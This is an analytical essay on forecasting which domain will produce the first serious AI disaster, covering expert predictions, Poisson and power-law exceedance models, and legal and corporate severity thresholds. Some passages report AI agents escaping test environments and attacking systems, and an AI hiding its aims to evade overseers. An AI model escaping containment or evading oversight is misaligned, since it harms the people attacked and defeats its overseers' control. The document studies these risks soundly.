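# How frequency, severity and the chosen threshold shape forecasts of the first serious AI disaster

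## What is being forecast, and why forecasters name different domains

Forecasters use "AI disaster" to mean an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes, or does much to cause, harm on the scale of a famous industrial or transport accident. AI systems have already played a part in many deaths, on the roads, in factories, in war and among users of chatbots, but few people would call any of those the first AI disaster. Researchers, engineers and journalists have tried to predict what the first one will be, and they name different domains, or broad areas in which AI could cause harm, such as consumer products, software operations, cyberattacks, infrastructure, military systems or biological weapons. Some of their disagreement is about the technology, but much of the rest arises because they usually don't specify how bad an event has to be before it counts.

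### Predictions that point to different domains

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 for his work on neural networks, expects the first disaster to strike infrastructure by the end of 2027. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he told the *Guardian* in early November 2026. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he does not necessarily mean a nuclear accident. He imagines an AI-powered attack on electricity generation that causes a huge brownout and takes down the world financial system, or the power grids, for an extended period. The attackers could be people using AI or AI systems acting on their own. Hinton pointed to recent cases in which AI agents, programs that take actions without waiting for a person, broke out of closed test environments and attacked government and corporate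 systems.

Hinton gives no number of deaths or sum of money, but he says that the world could recover and that the shock would make political leaders take notice. The comparison with Chernobyl does not show how large a disaster he means either, because the explosion and acute radiation sickness killed about thirty people within months, while projections of later cancer deaths run into the thousands. The choice of measure also matters, since a week without card payments might cost many billions of dollars but kill few people. In Kennedy's *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (2026), an article for Channel 4 News, Hinton also put "a significant chance" on AI exterminating humanity. This does not contradict his view that the world could recover from an AI Chernobyl, because the two events differ in severity.

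Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, used a different comparison in February 2026, when he warned of a "Hindenburg-style" disaster that would shatter confidence in the technology. Sample (2026), in *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'*, reports his argument that commercial pressure to win customers leads companies to release products before they understand the flaws. He cites the many chatbots with easily bypassed safeguards as evidence that this pressure outweighs caution. *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), from New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, gives two of his scenarios, a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. RNZ also presents the warning as a prediction that one such failure will happen, which is a stronger claim than that the risk has risen.

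The warning accompanied Wooldridge's Faraday Prize lecture at the Royal Society on 18 February. According to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026), he stressed that he was not attacking AI, and argued that current systems match patterns in vast bodies of data, whereas older software computes exact answers to well-defined problems. That is why they can do remarkable things and still fail unexpectedly. This argument about reliability leads naturally to a forecast of accidents in products that many people already use. Hinton's concern with deliberate attacks and runaway agents leads him to the power grid instead.

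Wooldridge measures severity by lost confidence in the technology. The Hindenburg, a German passenger airship, burned while landing in New Jersey in 1937, and 36 people died. The crash of the British airship R101 had killed 48 in 1930, but the Hindenburg became the symbol of airship disaster because cameras filmed it and passenger airship travel ended with it. An AI failure could destroy trust in the same way while killing few people, and a breach that grounded airlines for days might do so without killing anyone. Anyone who defines a serious disaster by deaths might not count such an event, even though it would fulfill Wooldridge's prediction.

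Sean Goedecke, a software engineer at GitHub, limited his June 2025 forecast, *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen*, to language models, the technology behind chatbots. He excluded self-driving cars, industrial accidents, military targeting and autonomous drones, though he acknowledged that AI in those areas had been involved in many more deaths. His forecast therefore excludes Wooldridge's lethal vehicle update, regardless of how likely it is. Goedecke started with the deaths that people had already linked to language models, which were suicides among users of companion chatbots such as those of Character.AI and Chai. He then considered a mass shooter encouraged by a chatbot, followed by bad AI advice that becomes part of public policy.

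Goedecke discounts both because he doubts the harm could be attributed to the AI. He thought language models were too weak at persuasion to turn anyone into a mass shooter, and when a government acts on bad advice, people will reasonably blame the government. An agent is different because it acts without a person carrying out its decision. He therefore bets on an "AI-powered Robodebt". Robodebt was an Australian scheme, begun in 2016, that automated the recovery of welfare debts so badly that the government pursued large numbers of people who owed nothing, and some killed themselves. Goedecke puts the number of suicides at three or more, possibly in the tens or hundreds. In the version he foresees, an agent connected to a debt-recovery, healthcare or landlord system harasses people, denies them coverage or evicts them.

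Goedecke states only one level of severity, "mass-casualty", and his own best guess may not meet it. Wrongful evictions and refused insurance claims can ruin many lives without killing anybody, and any deaths that follow happen one at a time, over months, and have other causes too. His argument about attribution also rests on conditions in mid-2025. He expected governments and large companies to connect only proven, safe models to high-stakes systems, and he thought the leading laboratories had so far succeeded in making safe ones. The escapes that Hinton cited seventeen months later weaken that assumption, so they also weaken the case for expecting a clumsy bureaucratic agent to cause a disaster before a hostile one does.

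### The comparison with railways and airlines

Goedecke puts his prediction in the context of two earlier technologies, railways and aviation. The locomotive Locomotion No. 1 began carrying passengers in September 1825, and the first mass-casualty railway disaster came almost seventeen years later, in May 1842, when a train bound for Paris derailed and burned. At least fifty people died, and some estimates reach 200. He dates the first passenger flight to May 1908 and the first mass-casualty airline disaster to eleven years later, when an aircraft bound for Milan broke up in the air, killing all twelve passengers. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so waits of the same length would put the first mass-casualty disaster involving a language model between 2033 and 2039, though Goedecke does not draw that conclusion.

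He would have had little basis for doing so, because two cases are few and calendar years are a poor measure of exposure. The early railways added passengers slowly because somebody had to lay track, whereas a company can release a new model to millions of people in a day. The comparison is more useful for showing that the choice of threshold can move the date of the "first disaster" by more than a decade. It counts twelve deaths as mass casualties in aviation, but the railway figure is at least fifty. By the railway figure, the Milan flight no longer qualifies and the wait in aviation is longer than eleven years. With a threshold of one death, the wait for the railways falls to five years at most, because a locomotive killed the politician William Huskisson at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830.

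### Severity, threshold and frequency

Road crashes and dam failures in the United States illustrate the basic terms. An event is one crash or one dam failure. Severity is how much harm the event does, measured in deaths or in money lost. Frequency is the number of harmful events per year in a domain. It means little without a stated minimum severity, because a count of all road crashes, including every dented bumper, is far larger than a count of fatal ones. The threshold is the severity an event must reach to count as a serious disaster.

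The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which compared the dangers of nuclear power with more familiar ones, defined risk by both likelihood and consequences. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in 1979, which is a good reason to leave the reactor estimates aside, but the figures for road deaths came from ordinary government statistics. Motor vehicles were the largest cause of accidental death in the country. They killed 55,791 Americans in 1969, about half of all accidental deaths and roughly six people an hour, while air travel killed 1,778. Yet the study's chart of how often man-made accidents kill ten, a hundred or a thousand people at once has no line for cars. Its compilers said they lacked the data, and they gave the annual toll of about 50,000 deaths in a note under the chart.

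Dam failures have nearly the opposite profile. Few of them kill anyone, but a handful have been terrible. FEMA (2021), the US government's emergency management agency, lists the failures at Johnstown, Pennsylvania, in 1889, with 2,209 deaths; Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, in 1972, with 125 deaths and 3,000 people left homeless; Teton, Idaho, in 1976, with 11 deaths and a cost of $1 billion; and Toccoa Falls, Georgia, in 1977, with 37 deaths. If the threshold is one death, the next qualifying event in the United States will be a road crash, probably within the hour. At a threshold of a hundred deaths, almost no road crashes qualify, but Johnstown and Buffalo Creek still do. At a thousand, only Johnstown does. The choice between deaths and money matters as much as the level. Teton is far below a threshold of a hundred deaths but meets one of $1 billion.

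The number of people a single event can reach explains much of the contrast. A crash can usually kill only those in or near a few vehicles, whereas a flood can reach everyone in the valley. Where severity has no such tight limit, it often has a heavy tail, so very large events are rare but far more common than a bell curve would allow. Human height follows a bell curve closely enough that the tallest man on record was less than twice the average height. Disaster death tolls vary much more. *Recent trends in major natural disasters and industrial accidents*, in the magazine *Resources*, covers 1945 to 1986, when major natural disasters killed an average of 56,000 people a year. Three of them, an earthquake in the Soviet Union in 1948, a cyclone in Bangladesh in 1970 and an earthquake in China in 1976, killed more people than all the others combined. Without those three, the yearly average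 falls to about 25,000 and the average per disaster falls from 1,850 to 800.

When severity has a heavy tail, past events are a poor guide to future ones. Someone who had studied only the quieter years of that period would have badly underestimated how severe the next disaster could be, even with accurate records. The same problem applies to any AI domain that has not yet had a very large event.

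AI could also cause a major accident in a domain with a long record of minor ones. Road crashes stay small partly because each driver makes separate mistakes, but thousands of self-driving cars can run the same software, so one faulty update could cause thousands of crashes at once. Insurers call this accumulation, meaning that many losses occur together because they share a cause. Chatbots used by millions of people carry the same risk in principle, although they usually harm one user at a time, through that person's own actions.

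### Three questions that forecasts run together

A forecaster can ask which domain harms people most often, which will first produce an event above a given threshold, or which will do the most harm in total. Each question can have a different answer, as these invented figures for three domains show.

| Domain | Events | Deaths in each event | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and small | 1,000 a year | 1 | 1,000 |
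| Occasional and moderate | 1 every 5 years | 200 | 40 |
| Rare and enormous | 1 every 200 years | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |

The frequent, small events harm people most often. With a threshold of a hundred deaths, the first disaster will almost certainly be one of the occasional, moderate events, even though those events kill the fewest people over time. The rare, enormous events do the most harm on average, yet in about three out of five centuries they would kill nobody. If the threshold rises to a thousand deaths and the dangers stay the same, only a rare, enormous event can be the first disaster.

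Risk analysts have long kept these measures separate. *A Risk Comparison* (1981), a later study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives expected deaths for each hazard. For most hazards, it also gives a separate curve showing how often accidents of each size occur. It gives only expected deaths for coal, oil, gas and nuclear power because they had no record of catastrophes from which to draw a curve.

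Public argument about AI is less careful. In a reply to Wooldridge, flyingpenguin's *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares* objects that he treats "a present constant reality" as a single future event. This is a fair point about which harms are most common, but it does not bear on when a single event will be large enough to shatter confidence, since many small harms can go on for years without one.

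In the *Spectator* article *Where will AI strike first?*, Thomas (2026) makes the opposite mistake. He asks what the AI version of Chernobyl will be and considers a market crash set off by trading systems that all react the same way, self-driving cars that fail together after an update, a deepfake that starts a war, and an engineered virus. He considers the collapse of the film, television and video-game industries, probably before 2030, much more likely than any of these. He may be right that it will eliminate millions of jobs. But an industry's decline over several years belongs in a forecast of total harm, because it is not a single event. Its near-certainty is no evidence that it will reach any single-incident threshold before a market crash does.

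The question here is which domain will first produce an event above a stated threshold. A government dividing money among safety programmes might do better to ask about total harm, and a company that runs a chatbot has good reason to care most about the harms it causes every week. The first large event matters because, as Hinton and Wooldridge both say, it may change how leaders and the public treat the technology. It need not be the worst event or come from the most dangerous domain. To predict it, a forecaster needs the rate at which each domain produces events of at least the chosen size. A short formula then turns those rates into the chance that each domain comes first.

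## The mathematics of which domain crosses a threshold first

The standard model assumes that harmful events in each domain follow a Poisson process and vary randomly in severity. MIT OpenCourseWare introduces this process by dividing time into tiny slots, each with the same tiny chance of containing an event, independent of the others. The process has one parameter, λ (lambda), the average number of events per year. The average wait for an event is 1/λ years, and the chance of waiting more than t years is e^(−λt). Because the slots are independent, the process is memoryless, so a domain that has gone ten years without an event is no more likely to produce one tomorrow than it was at the start.

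*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) models catastrophes from advanced AI as a compound Poisson process, the insurers' term for events that arrive at random and cause random losses. Its categories include disrupted transport, compromised energy systems, engineered pathogens and military escalation, and each could have its own distribution of losses. The paper proposes that one group of people invent detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. It summarizes each category by multiplying the yearly rate of events by the average loss. That product measures total harm, so it doesn't show which category is most likely to produce the first disaster.

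### From frequency to exceedance rate

For any threshold u, let S(u) be the share of a domain's events that reach it. A domain with λ events a year then has an exceedance rate, in events per year, of

r(u) = λ × S(u)

If a domain has 200 harmful events a year and one in fifty reaches the threshold, its exceedance rate is four a year. The events that reach the threshold also form a Poisson process. The University of Iowa's *Properties of Poisson Processes* gives the example of an intersection where vehicles arrive at a rate of 20 a minute and 30% of them are trucks, so trucks arrive at random at a rate of 6 a minute. Large disasters correspond to the trucks. This reasoning assumes that an event's severity doesn't depend on its date or on the severity of earlier events.

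Engineers plot exceedance against severity. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* calls the plot an FN curve when harm is measured in deaths and an FD curve when it is measured in money. Both axes usually have logarithmic scales because the values span many powers of ten. The curves in the NRC's 1981 comparison of hazards were of this general kind. If each AI domain had a reliable curve, a forecaster could find the threshold on the horizontal axis and see which domain's curve was highest there. That domain would be the most likely to cross the threshold first.

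### The chance that each domain comes first

Suppose several domains run independently, and let R be the sum of their exceedance rates at the chosen threshold. For domain 1 to come first at time t, no domain may have reached the threshold before t, which has probability e^(−Rt). Domain 1 must then produce an event in the next instant dt, which has probability r₁ dt. Adding up the product over all possible times gives

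P(domain 1 comes first) = ∫ r₁ e^(−Rt) dt = r₁ / R

Each domain's chance of coming first is therefore its share of the combined exceedance rate. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Competing Exponentials* (2013) derives the same result for a race between three processes and checks it with three equal rates, which make all six finishing orders equally likely. A textbook passage, *Multiple Independent Poisson Processes*, derives it more simply by counting events. Over a long period of T years, the expected number of events is RT, of which r₁T come from domain 1, so domain 1 accounts for a fraction r₁/R. The same passage shows that an event's type is independent of its timing, so if the rates stay constant, knowing only that the first disaster came early doesn't change the probability that it came from a given domain.

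An exercise in TU Delft's *FN Curve* describes two earthquake faults. Fault A has a 10% chance each year of an earthquake that would kill 10 people, and fault B has a 1% chance of one that would kill 100, so each causes one expected death a year. If we treat those chances as yearly rates and set the threshold at ten deaths, the probability that fault A crosses it first is 0.10/0.11, or 91%. If the threshold is eleven deaths, only fault B can cross it, so fault B is certain to come first, after an average wait of 100 years.

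Many forecasts also have a deadline, like Hinton's end of 2027. The chance that domain 1 comes first and does so within H years is

(r₁ / R) × (1 − e^(−RH))

The second factor is the chance that at least one domain reaches the threshold in time. On its own, r₁/R is the chance that domain 1 gets there first, however long that takes, and at high thresholds it can take very long.

### Power-law tails and the crossover threshold

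To compare domains at many thresholds, one needs a formula for S(u). The most common choice for heavy tails is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of events above u falls as a power of u. Above some minimum severity u₀,

S(u) = (u / u₀)^(−α)

where α is the tail exponent. Raising the threshold tenfold divides the exceedance rate by 10^α. That is a division by about 32 when α is 1.5, by 6 when α is 0.8, and by only 2 when α is 0.3.

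The division is the same whether the threshold rises from $1 million to $10 million or from $1 billion to $10 billion. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* proves that only power laws have this "scale-free" property. (The exponent in that article is one larger than α here because it describes the density of events at a given size, not the share of events above that size.) According to the article, few real quantities follow a power law all the way down to small values, so the formula needs a minimum.

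Historical catastrophes fit the rule only above a certain severity. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* estimates that disasters that kill 1% of the population occur about 0.02 times a year, and those that kill 10% about 0.002 times a year. Frequency falls tenfold as severity rises tenfold, which corresponds to an α of 1. At the same α, disasters that kill 0.1% would occur 0.2 times a year, but the recorded rate is only 0.08.

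Two domains with Pareto tails are equally likely to come first where their exceedance rates are equal, so that λ₁(u/u₀)^(−α₁) = λ₂(u/u₀)^(−α₂). Solving for u gives the crossover threshold:

u* = u₀ × (λ₁ / λ₂)^(1 / (α₁ − α₂))

On logarithmic scales, each domain's rate of events above a threshold is a straight line with slope −α, and lines with different slopes cross exactly once. The crossing lies above the minimum threshold u₀ only if the more frequent domain also has the thinner tail. A domain that is both more frequent and heavier-tailed leads at every threshold above u₀, so the choice of threshold cannot explain a disagreement about which domain comes first.

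### An example with three domains

The figures in this example are invented, but they roughly match how forecasters tend to describe each domain. The minimum severity u₀ is $1 million.

| Domain | Events a year of at least $1 million (λ) | Tail exponent (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer and software failures | 500 | 1.5 |
| Infrastructure cyberattacks | 20 | 0.8 |
| Biological misuse | 0.01 | 0.3 |

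At a threshold of $1 billion, which is 1,000 times the minimum, the exceedance rate for software failures is 500 × 1,000^(−1.5), or 0.016 a year. The same calculation gives 0.080 for cyberattacks and 0.0013 for biological misuse. The three add up to 0.097, so cyberattacks have an 82% chance of coming first. Repeating this at other thresholds gives the following chances.

| Threshold | Software failures | Cyberattacks | Biological misuse | Average wait for the first event |
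|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 83% | 17% | 0.03% | 19 days |
| $1 billion | 16% | 82% | 1% | 10 years |
| $100 billion | 0.7% | 86% | 14% | 430 years |
| $10 trillion | 0.01% | 39% | 61% | 7,700 years |

Software failures are the most likely to cross the threshold first if it is below about $99 million, cyberattacks if it is between that and $4 trillion, and biological misuse if it is higher. Three forecasters could therefore accept every number in the first table and still name three different domains, if one used a threshold of $10 million, another $1 billion and the third $10 trillion. Biological misuse has a 61% chance of producing the first $10 trillion event, but the chance that any of the three domains produces one in the next ten years is only about 0.13%.

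A short record may not show which domain is more likely to cause the largest losses. A domain has a loss of at least u₀(λT)^(1/α) once every T years on average. In the example, this loss is $63 million for software failures and $42 million for cyberattacks when T is 1, but $290 million and $750 million when T is 10. After one year, the worst recorded event is more likely than not to be a software failure, but after ten years it is more likely to be a cyberattack, even though neither domain has changed. Biological misuse, with one event of any recorded size per century, would probably be missing from both records.

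### How much the answer depends on the inputs

Small changes in the tail exponent change the results substantially. If α for software failures is 1.2 instead of 1.5, their chance of crossing $1 billion first rises from 16% to 61%, and their crossover with cyberattacks moves from $99 million to about $3.1 billion. Doubling the number of software failures to 1,000 a year has a smaller effect, raising their chance at $1 billion to 28% and the crossover to about $270 million.

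The exponent α matters more than λ because its effect grows as the threshold rises further above the minimum. Lowering α by 0.3 doubles the exceedance rate at $10 million, but multiplies it by eight at $1 billion and by 32 at $100 billion. Doubling λ doubles the rate at every threshold.

Forecasters usually know more about frequency than about the exponent, α. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, describe the Hill method, a standard way to estimate α that measures how far the largest events in a sample spread out on a logarithmic scale. They suggest using roughly the top 1% to 5% of the data, which for 500 software failures is at most 25 events. The standard error of the estimate is about α divided by the square root of the number of events used, so 25 events and an α of 1.5 give a standard error of about 0.3. A year of detailed records would therefore leave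 an analyst unsure whether software failures or cyberattacks were more likely to pass $1 billion first.

Someone who thinks the two exponents are equally likely should average the resulting chances. For a threshold of $1 billion, the average of 16% and 61% gives software failures a 39% chance of crossing first, which reflects the uncertainty about the exponent better than either figure alone.

The uncertainty is much greater for biological misuse, because nobody could estimate an α of 0.3 from one event a century. If α is 0.2, biological misuse overtakes cyberattacks at about $320 billion. If it is 0.5, the crossover rises to $100 quadrillion, far more than all the wealth in the world, so cyberattacks lead at every high threshold that losses could reach. The bottom row of the results therefore depends almost entirely on an assumed tail shape that nobody has observed.

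The power law is an assumption, and replacing it can matter more than changing any of the numbers. Carpenter and colleagues use an exponential curve as their simplest illustration of random losses, though their method allows other curves. Suppose software failures above $1 million followed an exponential curve with the same average cost as in the example, $3 million. Five or six a year would still exceed $10 million, but none would exceed $100 million in any realistic period, whereas the power law gives one every two years. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* also discusses intermediate cases, such as forest fires, whose sizes may follow a power law up to a point and then fall off exponentially. If losses from cyberattacks had a hard limit of $1 trillion, biological misuse would account for almost all of the chance of crossing a $10 trillion threshold first, because software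 failures of that size are so rare.

### How far the first event exceeds the threshold

People who speak of the first serious disaster often picture something far above any threshold they would write down. In most domains the model implies a more modest event. Above any threshold u, Pareto severities have the same shape as before, with u as the new minimum. Half of the events that reach u are therefore smaller than

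u × 2^(1/α)

At a threshold of $1 billion, the median size of the first event is $1.6 billion if it is a software failure and $2.4 billion if it is a cyberattack. Across all three domains, the median is about $2.2 billion. The chance that the first event reaches ten times the threshold is 10^(−α), which is 3% for a software failure and 16% for a cyberattack.

Biological misuse is the exception because its tail is heavy. The median loss there is $10 billion, ten times the threshold, and one event in four would reach about $100 billion. If a biological attack came first, it could easily be far larger than the disaster the forecast described. The first disaster would also be a limited guide to how severe later ones could be. In the example, one would expect to see something like a $2 billion cyberattack first, and it would be weak evidence that cyberattacks can't cost $200 billion.

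### Rates that change and domains that start late

AI capabilities and the number of people using AI change quickly, so constant rates are at best an approximation. If every domain's rate grows by the same factor, each domain's chance of coming first stays the same and only the date changes. Wider use of AI might have this effect if it raised all the risks proportionally. The ranking can change only when some domains' rates grow faster than others, and the threshold then determines how much the difference matters.

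An extreme case is a domain that does not become dangerous until some date in the future. AI systems might not yet be good enough to carry out a certain type of attack, for example, but might become so in two years. To come first, a domain with a delay of T years needs all the others to stay below the threshold until then. If R is now the combined exceedance rate of the other domains and r is the late domain's own rate once it starts, its chance of coming first is

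e^(−RT) × r / (R + r)

Suppose that infrastructure cyberattacks in the example cannot happen for the first two years. Their chance of coming first changes as follows.

| Threshold | No delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 17% | practically zero |
| $100 million | 50% | 18% |
| $1 billion | 82% | 80% |
| $100 billion | 86% | 86% |

At $10 million, the other domains produce an event every 23 days on average, so the chance that they produce none in two years is less than one in a trillion. At $1 billion, they produce one about every 59 years, so starting two years late barely reduces a domain's chance of producing the first event. If a danger is "not here yet", that is therefore a strong reason to leave it out of a forecast about small disasters, but a weak reason to leave it out of one about enormous disasters.

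Growth that continues for years has a similar effect. Suppose the rate of biological misuse doubles every year while the other two rates stay constant. The first $10 million event comes too soon for this to matter, so biological misuse still has a 0.03% chance of causing it. The first $1 billion event takes long enough to arrive that the doubling raises this chance from 1% to about 46%. Ten doublings multiply a rate by about a thousand, so a forecaster should have a good reason for expecting such growth to last that long. Still, a forecast for a high threshold needs an estimate of how the rates will change, because present rates alone can put the wrong domain first.

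New domains also distort estimates from past data. Carpenter and colleagues allow for risks that begin at different dates by dividing the number of events in each category by the time since that category became possible. If a ten-year record contains three attacks of a type that became possible only two years ago, the rate is 1.5 a year. Dividing by the full ten years would give 0.3, making the new domain look five times safer than it is.

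### Why the likeliest first domain may not do the most harm

A domain's expected harm per year is its frequency multiplied by its average severity. For a Pareto distribution with α above 1, the average severity is u₀ × α/(α − 1). Software failures in the example cost an average of $3 million each, so the expected harm from 500 a year is $1.5 billion. The formula does not apply to cyberattacks and biological misuse, because their α is 1 or less, which makes the average infinite.

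Events of $10 million to $100 million cost ten times as much each as events of $1 million to $10 million, but they are 10^α times as rare. With an α of 1.5, the larger events add only about a third as much to the average as the smaller ones, and each further step up adds less again. With an α of 0.8, each step adds 1.6 times as much as the one before, and with an α of 0.3 it adds five times as much. In both of these cases, the sum grows without limit as one includes ever larger events.

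Even a simple process can have an infinite mean. Chen and Wang's simplest example is to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and divide 1 by it. The result exceeds 10 a tenth of the time and 100 a hundredth of the time, so its tail exponent is exactly 1 and its mean is infinite. Any actual list of such numbers has a finite average, but *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that this average can change greatly when the experiment is repeated, because it depends so much on the largest value drawn. Chen and Wang add that collecting more data does not help, since the average tends to infinity as the sample grows. If a domain's losses followed this pattern, its average loss to date would mostly reflect its worst event so far, and would usually be too low.

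Real losses are limited because there is only so much to destroy. Chen and Wang accept this but argue that models with infinite means often fit the data better over the range that matters, and that results based on a cap can vary with the cap chosen or even mislead. The example supports their argument. The next table gives expected losses per year when no single event can cause losses above a stated cap.

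| Cap on one event | Software failures | Cyberattacks | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.2 billion |
| $10 trillion | $1.5 billion | $2.4 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $100 trillion | $1.5 billion | $3.9 billion | $5.7 billion |

Biological misuse has by far the lowest expected harm with a cap of $1 trillion, but the highest with a cap of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. It still has only a 1% chance of producing the first $1 billion event. The cap doesn't change any domain's chance of reaching $1 billion first, because whether an event reaches a threshold does not depend on how much worse it might have been. A forecast of the first disaster can therefore avoid the problem of infinite means, but a comparison of total harm cannot, and its result may depend on the choice of cap.

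Carpenter and colleagues assume that the average loss in every category is finite. Unless losses are capped, this excludes power-law tails with an exponent of 1 or less, but Chen and Wang cite estimates below 1 for cyber losses and several other hazards. Carpenter and colleagues' summary figure, rate times average loss, depends on the assumption, though their method of writing scenarios does not. For a domain like biological misuse, underwriters would do better to estimate how often losses would exceed each of several thresholds.

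Very heavy tails also reverse the usual advice to spread risk. Suppose an operator replaces one large system with ten independent ones, each a tenth of the size, and attackers strike each of them as often as they struck the original. Attacks are then ten times as frequent and each does a tenth of the damage, which multiplies the rate of events above any given threshold by 10^(1−α). That rate falls by about two-thirds if α is 1.5, but rises by 58% if α is 0.8. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) recounts a more general result, that spreading an investment over independent Pareto risks with infinite means makes the total loss more likely to exceed any given level. Breaking up a system still helps if it puts a firm limit on the damage from one attack, because the tail is then no longer so heavy.

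### Where independence and constant rates fail

A Poisson process is a good approximation when events come from many independent sources, even if each source on its own is regular or erratic. Consumer products come fairly close to this because they involve many companies and millions of users, except where products share a model whose fault could affect all of them at once. Biological misuse fits less well because there may be very few people both able and willing to carry out an attack, and one arrest or one new tool could suddenly change the rate.

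Attacks can also come in waves. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real catastrophes are more likely to be "self-exciting" than memoryless, because the discovery of one new weakness may set off a series of attacks. The effect on the forecast depends on whether attacks in the same wave have similar severities. Suppose the 20 cyberattacks a year in the example come as two waves of ten. If their severities are unrelated, the chance of a very large one is almost the same as before. But if every attack in a wave does the same amount of damage, there are only two independent chances a year of a large loss. The chance that a cyberattack is the first event above $1 billion then falls from 82% to 32%, and a software failure becomes the most likely first event, at 63%.

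The model also assumes constant rates, although people react to smaller disasters. In the example, an average of about nine events costing between $100 million and $1 billion would happen before the first one above $1 billion. Companies and governments would be unlikely to ignore all nine, and might fix the weaknesses that caused them. That would lower the rate in the domains with the most warnings, but not in a domain with no minor accidents. The model therefore probably overstates the chance that a domain with frequent accidents will be the first to cross a high threshold, though attackers can also learn from each other's successes, which would raise the rate.

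Carpenter and colleagues suggest that memoryless arrivals may be a good model for an AI system that deliberately hid its aims, because such a system would avoid any pattern that helped people predict when it would act. They also warn that it might choose harms its overseers had not imagined. If so, better defences in one domain could raise the rate in another, and the domains would no longer be independent.

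Finally, a single event can belong to more than one domain. Damage to a power grid can spread to transport and financial markets, and an attack on the grid may begin with a faulty AI product. The first-domain formula still works if such mixed events have their own category and rate, but a forecast that must name one domain needs a rule for assigning them. Suppose half of the cyberattacks above $1 billion in the example got in through a faulty AI product. Counting those attacks as software failures would give software failures a 58% chance of coming first and cyberattacks 41%, although the events themselves would be the same.

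## How laws, researchers and forecasting questions define a serious disaster

Laws, companies and forecasters have set very different thresholds for a serious AI event. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) has one of the lowest, counting any alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in damage, as examples of catastrophic harm, which is among the highest thresholds. Most definitions with numbers set one threshold for deaths and another for monetary damage, and an event needs to meet only one.

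### Laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have behaved in one of three ways:

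- It gave expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carried out a cyberattack or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

Under the law, any harm that results from the risk is a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report within 15 days. The term also covers much smaller events, such as a loss of control of a frontier model that injures one person.

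The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives the state's RAISE Act the same thresholds, the same three behaviours and the same single-incident rule, but a reporting deadline of 72 hours. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states started with thresholds of 100 people or $1 billion, according to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 and, for the RAISE Act before its amendment, Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*. Legislators later halved the deaths criterion to 50 people and kept the $1 billion criterion, which made it easier for a lethal accident to qualify but not for a purely financial loss.

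The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" as any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a single death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The act sets no monetary threshold. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, reports that under the Commission's draft guidance even a temporary impairment of a bodily function can count as serious harm to health.

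A hiring tool that illegally rejects women could therefore cause a serious incident without injuring anyone. A blackout might not qualify as an infrastructure disruption, because the disruption has to be irreversible and operators usually restore the power. But if a patient died when a ventilator lost power, that death would make the blackout a serious incident.

Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the draft guidance applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models can instead follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets different reporting deadlines for different harms. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days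 to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They have ten days to report a death. For serious harm to health, property or the environment, the deadline is 15 days, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The deadlines make more sense as a guide to how quickly others need a warning than as a guide to severity, since companies get more time to report a death than a security breach that may hurt nobody.

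### Companies and researchers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher threshold. It counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company uses this definition to decide which abilities of its models to track most closely. These are currently biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

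The framework also has "capability thresholds", which describe what a model can do, so a model can cross one without harming anybody. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The definition of severe harm may soon change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

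OpenAI uses a lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the Californian and European rules. The framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. An event could therefore be a catastrophe under this framework but fall far short of severe harm under OpenAI's other document.

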